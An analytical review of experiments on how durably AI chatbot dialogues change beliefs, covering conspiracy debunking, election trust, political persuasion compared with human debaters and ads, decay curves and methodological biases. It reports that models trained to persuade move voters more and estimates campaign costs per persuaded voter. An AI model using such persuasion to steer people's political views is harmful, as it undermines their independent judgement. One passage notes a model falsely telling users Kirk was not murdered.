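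If the gap between the groups did halve, from 13.1 points to about 6.4, the control group must have ended up nearly 6 points below its starting level. Nearly half of the treated group's remaining 12-point drop would then have happened without the dialogue. Some of the effect did last, though, because belief was still lower in the treated group than in the control group at the follow-up. If the effect kept halving about every five weeks, roughly a third would remain after two months, whereas the 2024 experiment reported almost no loss by then.

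The control group's decline also affects how we read the 2024 result, because the published two-month estimate may have been an average across both groups. In the antisemitism experiment, such an average could have hidden a shrinking gap between the groups. Belief rose by 2.9 points in the treated group between the conversation and the follow-up, so if the gap halved, belief fell by nearly 4 points in the control group. With the 2024 experiment's 60:40 split, the average change would be about 0.2 points, and the effect would seem to have lasted in full. This doesn't show that the 2024 effect shrank, but only a separate comparison of the two groups at two months can settle whether it did.

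The dialogue had no detectable effect on feelings towards Jews across the whole sample. Among the 266 people who started with unfavourable views, it raised ratings by 7.3 points on the day. The individual-change method suggests that 53% of this increase remained at the follow-up, but the difference between the groups was no longer significant when they were compared directly.

### Trust in elections after two weeks

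In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity*, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, including Rand, used a much more intensive treatment. They note that earlier fact-checks of Trump's claims about the 2020 election had failed to raise Republicans' confidence in elections, perhaps because the corrections were too brief.

In the four days before the 2024 presidential election, 871 conservative Republicans were paid to take an online course. The treated group took about 24 short lessons on topics such as how officials track ballots and whether non-citizens had voted in 2020. The lessons also rebutted a false claim popular with Democrats, that the Trump campaign had worked with Russian officials to alter vote counts in 2016. The control group took a course on the three branches of government. Both groups earned bonuses for correct quiz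 answers, but not for changing their beliefs.

The lessons were mostly fixed text, which an AI tutor explained and answered questions about. The study therefore tests paid learning with some help from AI, not the kind of AI dialogue used in the other experiments. It can't show how much the tutor contributed.

The table gives the effects in points on a 100-point scale.

| Outcome | Participants | Immediate effect | Two weeks later | Retention share |
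|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in US elections generally | everyone | 9.6 | 3.6 | 38% |
| Trust in US elections generally | those distrustful at the start | 14.7 | 4.5 | 30% |
| Trust in the 2020 result | everyone | 10.9 | 3.4 | 32% |
| Trust in the 2020 result | those distrustful at the start | 15.2 | 5.1 | 33% |

"Durably" in the title means that an effect was still detectable, though most of it had gone. The implied half-life for the full sample is only eight to ten days. The effect in the fact-check experiments declined about as fast, with around 40% remaining after two weeks.

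The true share of the effect that lasted may be somewhat higher, because Stagnaro and colleagues assumed that people who skipped the follow-up had lost all of it. If those people had kept as much as everyone else, the shares for the full sample would rise to roughly 40% to 45%. The estimates are also imprecise. For general trust in elections, the uncertainty in the follow-up alone allows for a share between about 17% and 58%.

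Trump's victory between the two surveys may also have narrowed the gap. Republicans had less reason to suspect fraud once their candidate had won, and confidence in the control group did rise slightly. The treated group could have kept much of what it learned while the control group reached similar views for a different reason. Even then, the course made less of a difference by the second survey.

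### Theories about events that have just happened

Earlier variants of the conspiracy experiment had suggested that AI dialogues work mainly because of facts and evidence. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested the dialogues when few facts were available. They ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, and another 6 to 8 days after a gunman killed conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

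The two experiments included 1,514 people who held conspiratorial views of the event, 472 in one and 1,042 in the other. Half were assigned to talk with a version of Google's Gemini model that argued against their theory. A quarter read a fact sheet with 15 sourced pieces of information, and the remaining quarter debated cats and dogs with the AI.

| Fall in belief after the dialogue | Attempt on Trump | Killing of Kirk |
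|---|---|---|
| Compared with the unrelated chat | 7.0 points | 7.5 points |
| Compared with the fact sheet | 5.6 points (1.5 to 9.7) | 6.5 points (3.4 to 9.5) |

The fact sheet lowered belief by only about a point, so simply having the available facts doesn't explain the result. The dialogue's effect was about half as large as in the 2024 experiment. Because little was known about Trump's attacker, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. In 34 conversations after the second shooting, it wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. Leaving out these conversations hardly changed the immediate results.

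The researchers contacted both samples again but asked about different events. They never had people re-rate the theory they had discussed, so we can't tell whether the original change lasted. The follow-ups test whether a dialogue about one theory makes people more sceptical of others later.

Two months after the first attempt on Trump, police found another gunman on his property. Starting four days later, the researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers. People from the dialogue group had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth (odds ratio 0.52, interval 0.31 to 0.84), and about half the odds of saying that it would stay hidden from most people (0.48, interval 0.29 to 0.78).

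Halving the odds of a belief reduces the number of people who hold it by less than half. If 60% of the control group thought the truth would stay hidden, the odds would be 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 0.48 gives odds of 0.72, which corresponds to 42% of the dialogue group. An earlier version of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* covered only the Trump experiment and described treated participants as "half as likely" to believe the new theories.

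The Kirk follow-up was larger, and the researchers registered their plan for it in advance. About a month after the dialogues, they asked 872 of the original believers about a shooting and arson attack at a Mormon church in Michigan. Belief in conspiracy theories about the attack was only 0.5 points lower in the dialogue group, with an interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher. A spillover of more than a few points is therefore unlikely.

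The dialogue group scored 3.3 points lower on more general conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that hidden groups control world events (interval 0.1 to 6.6). But the group people had been in seemed to affect whether they returned for the survey. When the researchers adjusted for this, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Costello and colleagues compare the 3.3 points with the 2024 experiment's lasting 2.46-point drop in other conspiracy beliefs, but the 2.46-point figure leaves out the control group.

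They also applied the individual-change method. About 12% of the change in people's beliefs about Kirk's death carried over to the church attack, and 19% to the general conspiracy beliefs. They treat these results as only suggestive, because something else could have influenced both the rating after the conversation and the answers a month later. Neither percentage measures how much of the original change lasted, because the later questions were about different beliefs.

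The Trump follow-up may have been more successful because the new event closely resembled the old one. Someone who had just learned to be cautious about claims of a plot to kill Trump could apply that caution directly to a similar claim two months later, but less easily to claims about an attack on a church. The result could also be due to chance, because the sample was small. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes the Kirk follow-up as less conclusive and reports that the research has since appeared in the journal *PNAS*.

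### How much of the effect remains across topics

The table lists the later tests. "Shared" means the research team includes at least one author of the 2024 paper. Sample sizes in parentheses are for the follow-up.

| Topic | Model | Sample | Research team | Immediate effect | Follow-up interval | Follow-up effect | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic theories | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,224 (896) | Rabb and colleagues, shared | 13.1 points | about 5 weeks | still detectable | about 49%, from individual changes |
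| Trust in elections | AI tutor with written lessons | 871 (about 693) | Stagnaro and colleagues, shared | 9.6 and 10.9 points | 2 weeks | 3.6 and 3.4 points | 38% and 32% |
| Attempt on Trump | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 472 (270) | Costello and colleagues, shared | 7.0 points | 2 months | fewer theories about a new event | original belief not measured |
| Killing of Kirk | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,042 (872) | Costello and colleagues, shared | 7.5 points | about 1 month | no clear effect on theories about a new event | original belief not measured |
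| Fraud in the 2020 election | mainly GPT-4 Turbo | 1,768 in two studies | Hopkins and colleagues, shared | about 3 to 4 points | none | – | – |
| Various theories, questions only | custom chatbot | 2,036, including other tasks | Meyer and colleagues, independent | belief fell, no untreated group | none | – | – |
| Theories chosen by DebunkBot visitors | GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | website visitors | Dollman, independent analysis of the team's data | 61% less certain, no control group | none | – | – |
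| Dartmouth experiments | not reported | not reported | Nyhan and students, independent | reproduced, size not reported | not reported | – | – |

All of these persistence results come from teams that share at least one author with the 2024 paper. The Dartmouth experiments would be an exception if they included a later survey.

In both later results, the effect on beliefs that people had discussed or studied partly lasted, but less than the nearly full retention reported in 2024. The spillover to new events ranged from a sizeable effect after the second assassination attempt on Trump to no detectable effect after the church attack.

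Shared authorship is no reason to dismiss these follow-ups, because the researchers reported much lower retention than in their own best-known paper. You would not expect that if they were looking only for lasting effects. But the follow-ups also recruited participants through CloudResearch, the company that supplied the 2024 sample. If its regular survey-takers are unusually open to evidence, or unusually consistent when they answer the same question twice, all of these results could share the same error.

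## Do AI conversations about politics last as long?

AI dialogues about politics can change opinions for weeks or months, but most of the change fades. About a third to just over half of the immediate effect remained after roughly a month, and about a seventh after five to ten months. In the 2024 conspiracy experiment, by contrast, almost none of the reported effect had faded after two months.

Some of the political evidence comes from researchers who had no part in the 2024 experiment. They recruited through Prolific, a different supplier of paid survey participants, so the habits of CloudResearch's regular survey-takers can't explain their results.

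### Policy attitudes after one month

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covers three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked about political issues with one of 19 language models. The models argued for a set position, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The shares of the persuasive effect that lasted, 36% and 42%, come from a follow-up to the first experiment and apply to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

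Some participants read a 200-word argument by GPT-4o instead of talking with it. The conversation moved opinion 2.9 points more than the text, a 41% larger effect. This implies that the conversation moved opinion by about 10 points and the text by about 7. With GPT-4.5, a larger model, the conversation was 52% more persuasive.

A larger effect may not last longer. About 4 of the conversation's 10 points remained after a month. If the text had kept half of its effect, as the op-eds did in Coppock, Ekins and Kirby's experiment, about 3.6 points would have remained. This calculation combines two unrelated studies, but it shows how a clear initial advantage could almost disappear within weeks.

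The researchers also randomly varied the instructions they gave the models for persuading people. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best when persuasion was measured that same day. Telling it to imitate deep canvassing worked worse than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing may need a visitor with real experiences to share, or the models may have imitated it badly.

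Training AI models specifically to persuade raised their immediate effect by up to 51%. The one-month results don't show whether those gains last, because the first experiment didn't use this training.

### Voting intentions in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested AI dialogues before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, then asked how they would vote if the election were held that day.

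The table shows how many percentage points more likely people were to choose a candidate when the AI had argued for that candidate rather than for the opponent.

| Election | Candidate | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) |
| | Donald Trump | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) |
| | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
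| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

These figures include movement in both directions. People who heard the case for Carney became 5.0 points more likely to choose him than before the conversation. Much of the remaining gap presumably came from people who heard the case for Poilievre and moved away from Carney. A comparison with a neutral control group would probably have shown a smaller effect.

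The effects were smallest in the American presidential race, which fits the evidence that canvassing barely moves voters in American general elections. Telling the AI to avoid facts and evidence reduced the effect for Poilievre in Canada by 6.9 points.

According to a summary of the paper, roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later, which implies a half-life of about three weeks. The supplement separately describes follow-up methods only for the American experiment, so the figure may not apply to Canada or Poland. If the American effect on voting intentions faded at that rate, about one point or less would remain after the same period.

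The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects could differ in a real campaign.

### Chatbots compared with videos and campaign ads

Lin and colleagues describe the effects of their AI conversations on candidate preference as larger than those typical of video ads. But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that the ad effects came from earlier experiments. The participants and conditions differed, so the comparison can't show that the AI itself caused the larger effects.

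*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) directly compares a chatbot with a persuasive video. In December 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 5,198 people to one of these or to an unrelated video. The chatbot, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued that unauthorized immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Its instructions, which drew on training materials for persuasive doorstep conversations, were to listen, show compassion and keep each reply under about 60 words. In the three-minute persuasive video, a teacher explained why he supported the policy.

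Five weeks later, 3,412 people answered the questions again. The table gives the effects on a five-point scale. The retention shares use data from everyone who answered each survey, and their ranges reflect only the uncertainty in the follow-up.

| | Immediate effect | After five weeks | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.363 | 0.206 | 57% (39% to 74%) |
| Video of a teacher | 0.349 | 0.196 | 56% (35% to 78%) |

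The video couldn't respond to its viewers, yet its effect seems to have lasted as well as the chatbot's. The video's effect also lasted far longer than those of the television ads, so the ads' effects can't have faded only because they were on video. But the researchers chose this video because it had worked well in an earlier study, and participants had to watch it as part of a paid survey.

A three-minute video is also much longer than a typical campaign ad. In March 2025, Chen and colleagues compared a newer chatbot with 30- to 60-second ads on three issues, and in August, Chen, Kalla and Le tested four models on two of those issues. The table shows the immediate effects in percentage points. Neither experiment included a follow-up survey.

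| Issue | Date | Chatbot | Campaign ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuition for immigrants | March 2025 | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| | August 2025 | 20.3 | 13.5 |
| Minimum wage | March 2025 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| | August 2025 | 13.6 | 5.9 (adjusted from March) |
| Transgender people's use of restrooms | March 2025 | 6.0 | 9.8 |

In March, chatbots and ads were about equally persuasive on average. In August the chatbots were clearly more persuasive, and Chen and colleagues conclude that newer models have overtaken campaign ads. That conclusion calls for caution, because the table shows that the chatbots' effects had hardly changed. Their lead on immigration grew because the ad did worse in August. On the minimum wage, a technical fault in August replaced the ad with a blank page, so the researchers reweighted the March result to match the new participants, which lowered the ad's estimated effect from 9.7 to 5.9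 points.

The researchers also used the persistence results to estimate the cost of persuading a voter. Assuming that a conversation shifts 5 people in 100 for at least a month, they estimated $48 to $74 for chatbots and $100 for video ads. But they also assumed that a chatbot would work as well in a real campaign as in the survey, while an ad would keep only 1% of its survey effect. That 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts they questioned. The median guess, 14%, would lower the cost for ads to about $7 per voter.

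Campaigns would also struggle to start enough conversations. The researchers offered people $1 through Facebook's parent company, Meta, to talk with the chatbot. The offer reached 8,253 users but led to only 73 conversations in which the user sent at least two messages.

### AI and human persuaders after five to ten months

Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer than any of these teams to follow up, and they included live human persuaders in the same experiments. Participants didn't know whether they were talking with a person or an AI, so beliefs about chatbots probably don't explain much of the difference. Each conversation was about one of ten stances on British policy that the debaters had chosen because they expected to argue them well.

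The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to international debating champions. The table shows their immediate effects and AI's lead over them, in points.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (95% interval) | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 |
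| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 |

The coached debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI was still more persuasive. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the uncoached debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it no longer outperformed the coached debaters, which suggests that its advantage had come from making more factual claims.

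In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked everyone to rate the same policies again. The median delay was ten months in the first two studies and five months in the study with canvassers. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of humans from 7.3 to 0.4. That left 14% of the AI effect and 5% of the human effect, but the human estimate is too imprecise to show that the AI effect faded more slowly.

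AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans (interval 0.5 to 2.4), but that may be only because it started ahead. Ignoring the uncertainty in the immediate effects, the data are consistent with AI and humans both keeping the same share of their initial effect, which could be anywhere from about 9% to 25%.

Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether AI's effect might fade faster because its long, quick replies may have left people less time to think of counterarguments. Attitudes formed with less thought tend not to last as long. The researchers saw no sign of faster fading, since AI retained at least as large a share of its initial effect as the humans did. But the interval for the human effect allows for a retention share of up to 26%, so AI's effect could still fade faster.

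In the fourth study, people talked with an AI or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and could donate again. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. The gap between AI and the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4, though the interval (−2.2 to 5.0) includes values up to about a third of the original gap.

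The effect on willingness to give may have faded, but the charity keeps the money it received on the first day. A short-lived change can matter a great deal if people act on it immediately, as with an ad shown just before an election.

### Does the decay slow down?

If 40% of AI's effect had survived each month, almost nothing would have remained after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found 1.9 points. Some participants had a shorter delay, but even after five months, constant decay would leave only 0.13 points, below the lower end of their interval.

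If the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months at a constant rate, it kept about 83% of its size each month. That is twice the share that remained after one month in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. One constant rate can't fit both results, but a decline that starts fast and then slows can.

The next table compares three curves that all leave 40% of the effect after one month. The first uses constant decay. The second is the power curve that Hill and colleagues used for television ads, with *d* set to 0.27. In the third, 14% of the effect never fades and the rest has a half-life of about 17 days.

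| Time | Constant decay | Power curve | Lasting part of 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 months | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| 3 months | 6% | 30% | 16% |
| 5 months | 1% | 26% | 14% |
| 10 months | 0.01% | 22% | 14% |

The power curve predicts about 2.8 points after ten months, which is within the interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The third curve matches the observed 1.9 points because I set its lasting part to 14%, so the match isn't evidence for a permanent effect.

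The average effect could also fade more slowly over time even if each person's change of opinion faded at a constant rate. Suppose 70% of the initial effect comes from people whose change halves every 12 days, and 30% from people whose change halves every nine months. About 40% of the initial effect would remain after one month and 14% after ten months. At ten months, nearly all of the remaining effect would come from the second group.

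All these calculations combine different studies, models and issues. The one-month result comes from GPT-4o, which used a range of persuasion strategies on a wide variety of topics. The later study used six models, all told to provide information, on ten issues. Its effects may have faded more slowly from the start, in which case there would be no slowdown to explain. To find out, researchers would need to survey people at several points after the same conversations. A survey at three months would be especially useful, because the curves are far apart by then.

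### Would repeated conversations add up?

People can talk with an AI many times, so the effect of one conversation may understate its influence. Suppose each conversation adds *e* points and a share *r* of the total survives until the next one. The effect just after the second conversation is *e* + *re*, and after the third it is *e* + *re* + *r*²*e*. As the conversations continue, it approaches

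e / (1 − r)

Suppose each conversation adds 10 points (*e* = 10) and 40% of the effect remains a month later (*r* = 0.4), which is close to the one-month results for GPT-4o. With monthly conversations, the total effect right after each one would be 10, 14, 15.6 and then 16.2 points, approaching 16.7. Eventually, it would drop to about 6.7 points just before each new conversation. The effect right after a conversation would therefore be at most two-thirds larger with monthly conversations than with a single one.

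More frequent conversations would leave less time for the effect to fade between them. With a half-life of 23 days, 81% of an effect remains after a week, and the formula puts the limit on the total effect of weekly conversations at about 53 points. Many people couldn't move that far before reaching the end of a 100-point scale, so the gains would have to shrink at some point.

They might shrink well before then, because the first conversation may use the strongest arguments and persuade the most persuadable people. A second reading of the COVID-19 fact-checks had no detectable extra effect, and each further viewing of a television ad on the same day adds less than the one before. But repetition could help people remember an argument, which would raise *r*. In the fact-check experiments with reminders, the effects lasted longer.

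The formula also assumes that effects decay at a constant rate. If 14% of each 10-point effect never faded, twelve monthly conversations would leave nearly 17 points of permanent change, and further conversations would add more. Whether decay slows therefore matters much more for repeated persuasion than for a single conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments on repeated conversations. In their studies of attitudes, participants had about four conversations each on average, but each conversation within a study was on a different issue, so the results can't show what happens when an AI makes the same case to someone repeatedly.

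In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each talked with the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. The topic was climate change, anxiety over mathematics or health misinformation. After every conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion and how convinced they still were of their initial arguments.

The paper describes the dataset but doesn't report how these ratings changed from week to week. Even the full data would be a poor basis for estimating *e* or *r*. Carrillo and colleagues describe no control group, and people's ratings of how much their opinion had changed don't show the direction of the change. The models also had instructions to point out fallacies in what people wrote rather than argue for a particular position.

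The 770 participants may also be unusually willing to keep talking with an AI. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four weeks, and the researchers removed some of them after quality checks. The data are public, so other researchers could at least check whether people reported less change after the fourth conversation than after the first.

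## How much of the difference comes from how the studies were run?

Field experiments on campaigns and online experiments with AI differ in which participants they count, how they ask about opinions and how long they wait before asking again. Some of these differences only make an effect look larger or smaller, while others can make a fading effect look lasting.

### Exposure changes the size of an effect

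When researchers randomize television ads across media markets, they survey voters who saw the ads many times along with voters who never saw them. AI experiments include people who had the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone who left before the conversation began or failed a check on whether they were engaging with the task. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

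If an ad has no effect on people who miss it, then

average effect = c × effect on people who saw it

where c is the share who saw it. Suppose c is 20%, and the ad moves its viewers by 15 points at first and 6 points a month later. A survey of everyone would find 3 points and then 1.2. The retention share is 40% either way, because c appears in both measurements and cancels out.

Low exposure therefore can't explain why the Texas ads had an effect one week and almost none the next. But it could make a lasting effect too small to detect, since a poll that would easily detect a 6-point effect might miss a 1.2-point one.

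The average effect of AI dialogues would be diluted in the same way outside a paid survey. In Dollman's weekly counts, roughly one in ten visitors to the DebunkBot site finished. If one in ten people offered a dialogue completed it, and it moved their belief by 15 points, the average effect on everyone offered it would be 1.5 points, well below the 4.7 points in Texas.

Heavy exposure doesn't guarantee lasting change either, since the Fox viewers who watched CNN for a month went back to their earlier opinions.

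### Regression to the mean

The conspiracy experiment kept only believers, and a group chosen for its high ratings tends to score lower the next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If ratings are equally spread out on both occasions, the expected second rating is

second rating = m + r × (first rating − m)

where m is the average among everyone who took the first survey, believers or not, and r is the correlation between the two ratings when nobody tries to change them. With an m of 40 and an r of 0.8, people who first answered 80 will average 72 the next time. They have fallen 8 points without hearing any argument.

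A control group falls by the same amount, because random assignment gives both groups a similar share of people whose first answer was unusually high. Suppose a dialogue lowers belief by 15 points, and two months later half of that effect is gone and r has dropped to 0.65, since answers given further apart in time tend to agree less.

| Average belief | Before | Right after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
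| Control group | 80 | 72 | 66 |
| Treated group | 80 | 57 | 58.5 |
| Effect | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

The treated group has barely moved since the conversation and seems to have kept 93% of its initial drop. Only a comparison with the control group shows that half of the effect has disappeared. Choosing believers therefore doesn't bias the share retained when it is calculated by comparing the two groups, but it can badly distort a share calculated from the treated group alone.

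Starting beliefs can also affect how much people are persuaded, because those who already agree with a message have less room to move towards it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started at the 25th percentile of agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. The researchers think limited room may explain part of that difference.

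They also caution that people who wouldn't volunteer for such conversations may respond differently. But about six-sevenths of the effect faded among their own paid participants, so recruiting from a survey panel isn't enough to produce lasting change.

### Demand effects and remembered answers

In most of the AI follow-ups, the same researchers ask the same person to rate the same statement again. Participants can easily guess what the study is about, which makes demand effects more likely. A common remedy, described in a World Bank blog post, is to run the survey at a different time from the programme and have different people run it. Several campaign experiments, including those in Texas and Miami and the televised issue-ad experiment, hid the connection between treatment and survey.

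Direct tests suggest that demand effects are usually small in online surveys. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and randomly told some of them what the researchers hoped to find, but this didn't alter the treatment effects. Even offering participants money to answer as the researchers expected didn't consistently produce a demand effect.

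Researchers can also create a demand effect on purpose and see how far it shifts the answers. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) tried this in seven experiments with laboratory games. In a persuasion study, researchers could tell half of each group that they expect high ratings and the other half that they expect low ones.

Suppose these hints shift answers by 3 points in either direction, and that without them the treated group would average 64 and the control group 79. The 15-point effect could then be as small as 9 points (67 against 76) or as large as 21 (61 against 82). The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem, and that bounds of this kind work well when doubts remain.

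Hopkins and colleagues provide a rougher check on AI dialogues. In their second study, one group talked with a model that rejected the claim of election fraud but was told not to use facts or reasoning. Participants could easily tell which answer the AI favoured. The table compares both this group and the group that heard evidence with people who discussed cats and dogs. It gives the change in points, with standard errors in parentheses.

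| | Disagreement without evidence | Dialogue with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own account of the election | +0.1 (0.9) | −3.1 (1.0) |
| Belief that fraud changed the outcome | −3.3 (1.3) | −2.8 (1.3) |

A demand effect could explain all of the change in the second row, but not the change in the first. Plain disagreement may also have sincerely persuaded some people, so the 3.3 points may not all be a demand effect. In the antisemitism experiment, too, the warning alone had far less effect than the dialogue.

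Hackenburg and colleagues argue that participants' wish to please the researchers can't easily explain an effect that lasts months. This is fairly convincing for their own study, in which most participants waited around ten months. If that wish had added the same amount to both measurements, it could account for only the part of the effect that remained at follow-up. That was about 2 of the original 12.9 points, or just over 3 at the top of the follow-up estimate's interval. The argument doesn't cover the other 11 points, some of which could have come from a wish to please that later wore off.

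Remembered answers are harder to rule out. Someone who answered 40 after a dialogue may answer 40 again to be consistent, even if their belief has crept back up. If a share k of participants repeat their earlier answer and the rest answer afresh, then

observed retention share = k + (1 − k) × true retention share

With a k of 30%, the 49% reported for antisemitic theories would correspond to a true share of only 27%.

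In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, k was probably no more than about 14%, because only that much of the effect remained. It could be much higher after five weeks or two months. The conspiracy experiments also made remembering easier, because they asked for one rating of a sentence about the participant's own theory, while Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three ratings for each policy. The point about lasting effects is therefore weaker for the conspiracy results. Researchers could test it by asking people to recall their previous rating, or by giving a random half of them a differently worded question.

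### People who don't return

Suppose 70% of participants return for a follow-up and show a 12-point effect, while those who stay away have kept none of theirs. The effect in the full sample is

0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 0 = 8.4 points

If the immediate effect was 15 points for everyone, the retention share falls from 80% to 56%.

Even when the treated and control groups return at equal rates, dropout can bias the estimate of how much of the effect lasts. A dialogue might lower belief by 20 points in 70% of the treated group and do nothing to the other 30%, for an average of 14. Suppose the unpersuaded 30% skip the follow-up, and so does a random 30% of the control group. If half of the change has faded among the treated people who return, the researchers will find a 10-point effect and may report that 71% of the original 14 points remains. Comparing the 10 points with the 20-point immediate effect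 among those same people gives the correct share, 50%.

People may be more likely to leave a chat when an AI argues with them. In the first study by Hopkins and colleagues, 6.9% dropped out when the model merely disagreed with them, compared with 15.1% when it argued from evidence.

In their second study, 12% to 15% of each group dropped out. When the researchers assumed that these people hadn't changed their minds, the dialogue's effect on confidence shrank from 4.4 points to 3.9, and its effect on belief in fraud from 3.6 to 2.9. These estimates come from their primary analysis and are somewhat larger than those in the table above. The check covers only the immediate effect.

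Hackenburg and colleagues had to deal with dropout twice. During the original sessions, between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants left without giving a final answer, and in two of the four studies the rate differed between groups. They calculated Lee bounds, which show how far such a difference could distort a result. The method removes the highest answers from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups have lost the same share, then repeats the calculation with the lowest answers removed instead. AI's lead over the human persuaders stayed above zero in both calculations.

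In the three studies of attitudes, return rates at the later survey didn't differ between the AI and human groups. AI's lead also remained when the researchers reweighted the sample and calculated bounds. These checks mainly support the comparison between AI and humans. AI's own retention would be lower if the 31% who didn't return had kept none of the effect. The remaining effect would then be 1.3 points instead of 1.9, and the share retained would be 10% instead of 14%.

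The corrected archive from Costello and colleagues includes answers from both follow-ups and a file showing where people dropped out, so other researchers can check whether the conversation initially worked better on people who returned than on those who didn't.

If the effect had faded as quickly as that of television ads, attrition alone couldn't account for the published two-month result. Suppose the 68% of participants who returned had kept the full 16.8-point drop in belief, but only 10% of the effect remained in the whole sample. The missing 32% would then have to be, on average, about 30 points more convinced of their theory than if they had never had the dialogue.

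### Comparing effects after the same time

Retention shares are comparable only at similar intervals after the message, so the table groups the main estimates by that interval. Where it gives two figures for presidential ads, they come from the power and exponential curves.

| Time | Ads and canvassing | Fixed text or video in a survey | AI dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 weeks | Texas ads: about 0%; presidential ads after one week: 28% or 64% | Op-eds: 50%; election fact-checks: 49%, then 34% | Conspiracy theories: nearly all |
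| 4 to 6 weeks | Presidential ads: 10% or 7%; immigration canvassing: 55% | Op-eds: 50%; tuition video: 56%; US COVID-19 fact-checks: at most 24% | Antisemitic theories: 49%; British policy: 36% to 42%; tuition chatbot: 57% |
| 2 to 3 months | Miami canvassing: detectable, share unclear | British COVID-19 fact-checks: at most 35% | Conspiracy theories: nearly all (provisional) |
| 4 to 10 months | Immigration canvassing: 73% | – | British policy: 14% |

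At four to six weeks, the AI effects had clearly outlasted those of ads, but not those of op-eds, the tuition video or immigration canvassing. The 14% in the last row doesn't show that AI dialogues fade faster than op-eds, because nobody followed the op-ed readers past thirty days.

Most of these decay curves have very few points. The 2024 experiment had two follow-ups, but each of the other AI estimates comes from a single follow-up, which can't show the shape of the decay. The Miami canvassing experiment had four surveys, but the questions changed between them. Hill and colleagues used daily interviews, but the advertising wasn't randomized.

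The studies also differ in when they take the first measurement. Participants in AI experiments give a rating within minutes, while the Texas estimate covers a whole week, so some of the ads were already several days old. If part of the ads' effect had faded by then, it would look more durable than it was. Correcting for this would widen the gap between television and AI.

### How much of the contrast could be false?

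Exposure and the selection of believers as participants mainly affect the size of an effect. Participants remembering their earlier answers, selective dropout and mismatched follow-up intervals can create a false difference in how long effects last. So can regression to the mean when researchers leave out the control group. Demand effects can bias the comparison in either direction, depending on whether they wear off.

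The next table applies two pessimistic assumptions to the reported retention shares. The first is that 30% of returning participants repeated their earlier answer, which is an illustrative figure, not an estimate. The second is that participants who didn't return kept none of the effect. For the 2024 experiment, the table starts from 86%, the lowest share compatible with the published interval.

| Experiment | Reported share | Allowing for repeated answers | Allowing for dropout as well |
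|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories, 2 months | 86% | 80% | 54% |
| Tuition chatbot, 5 weeks | 57% | 39% | 25% |
| Tuition video, 5 weeks | 56% | 37% | 24% |
| Antisemitic theories, 5 weeks | 49% | 27% | 20% |

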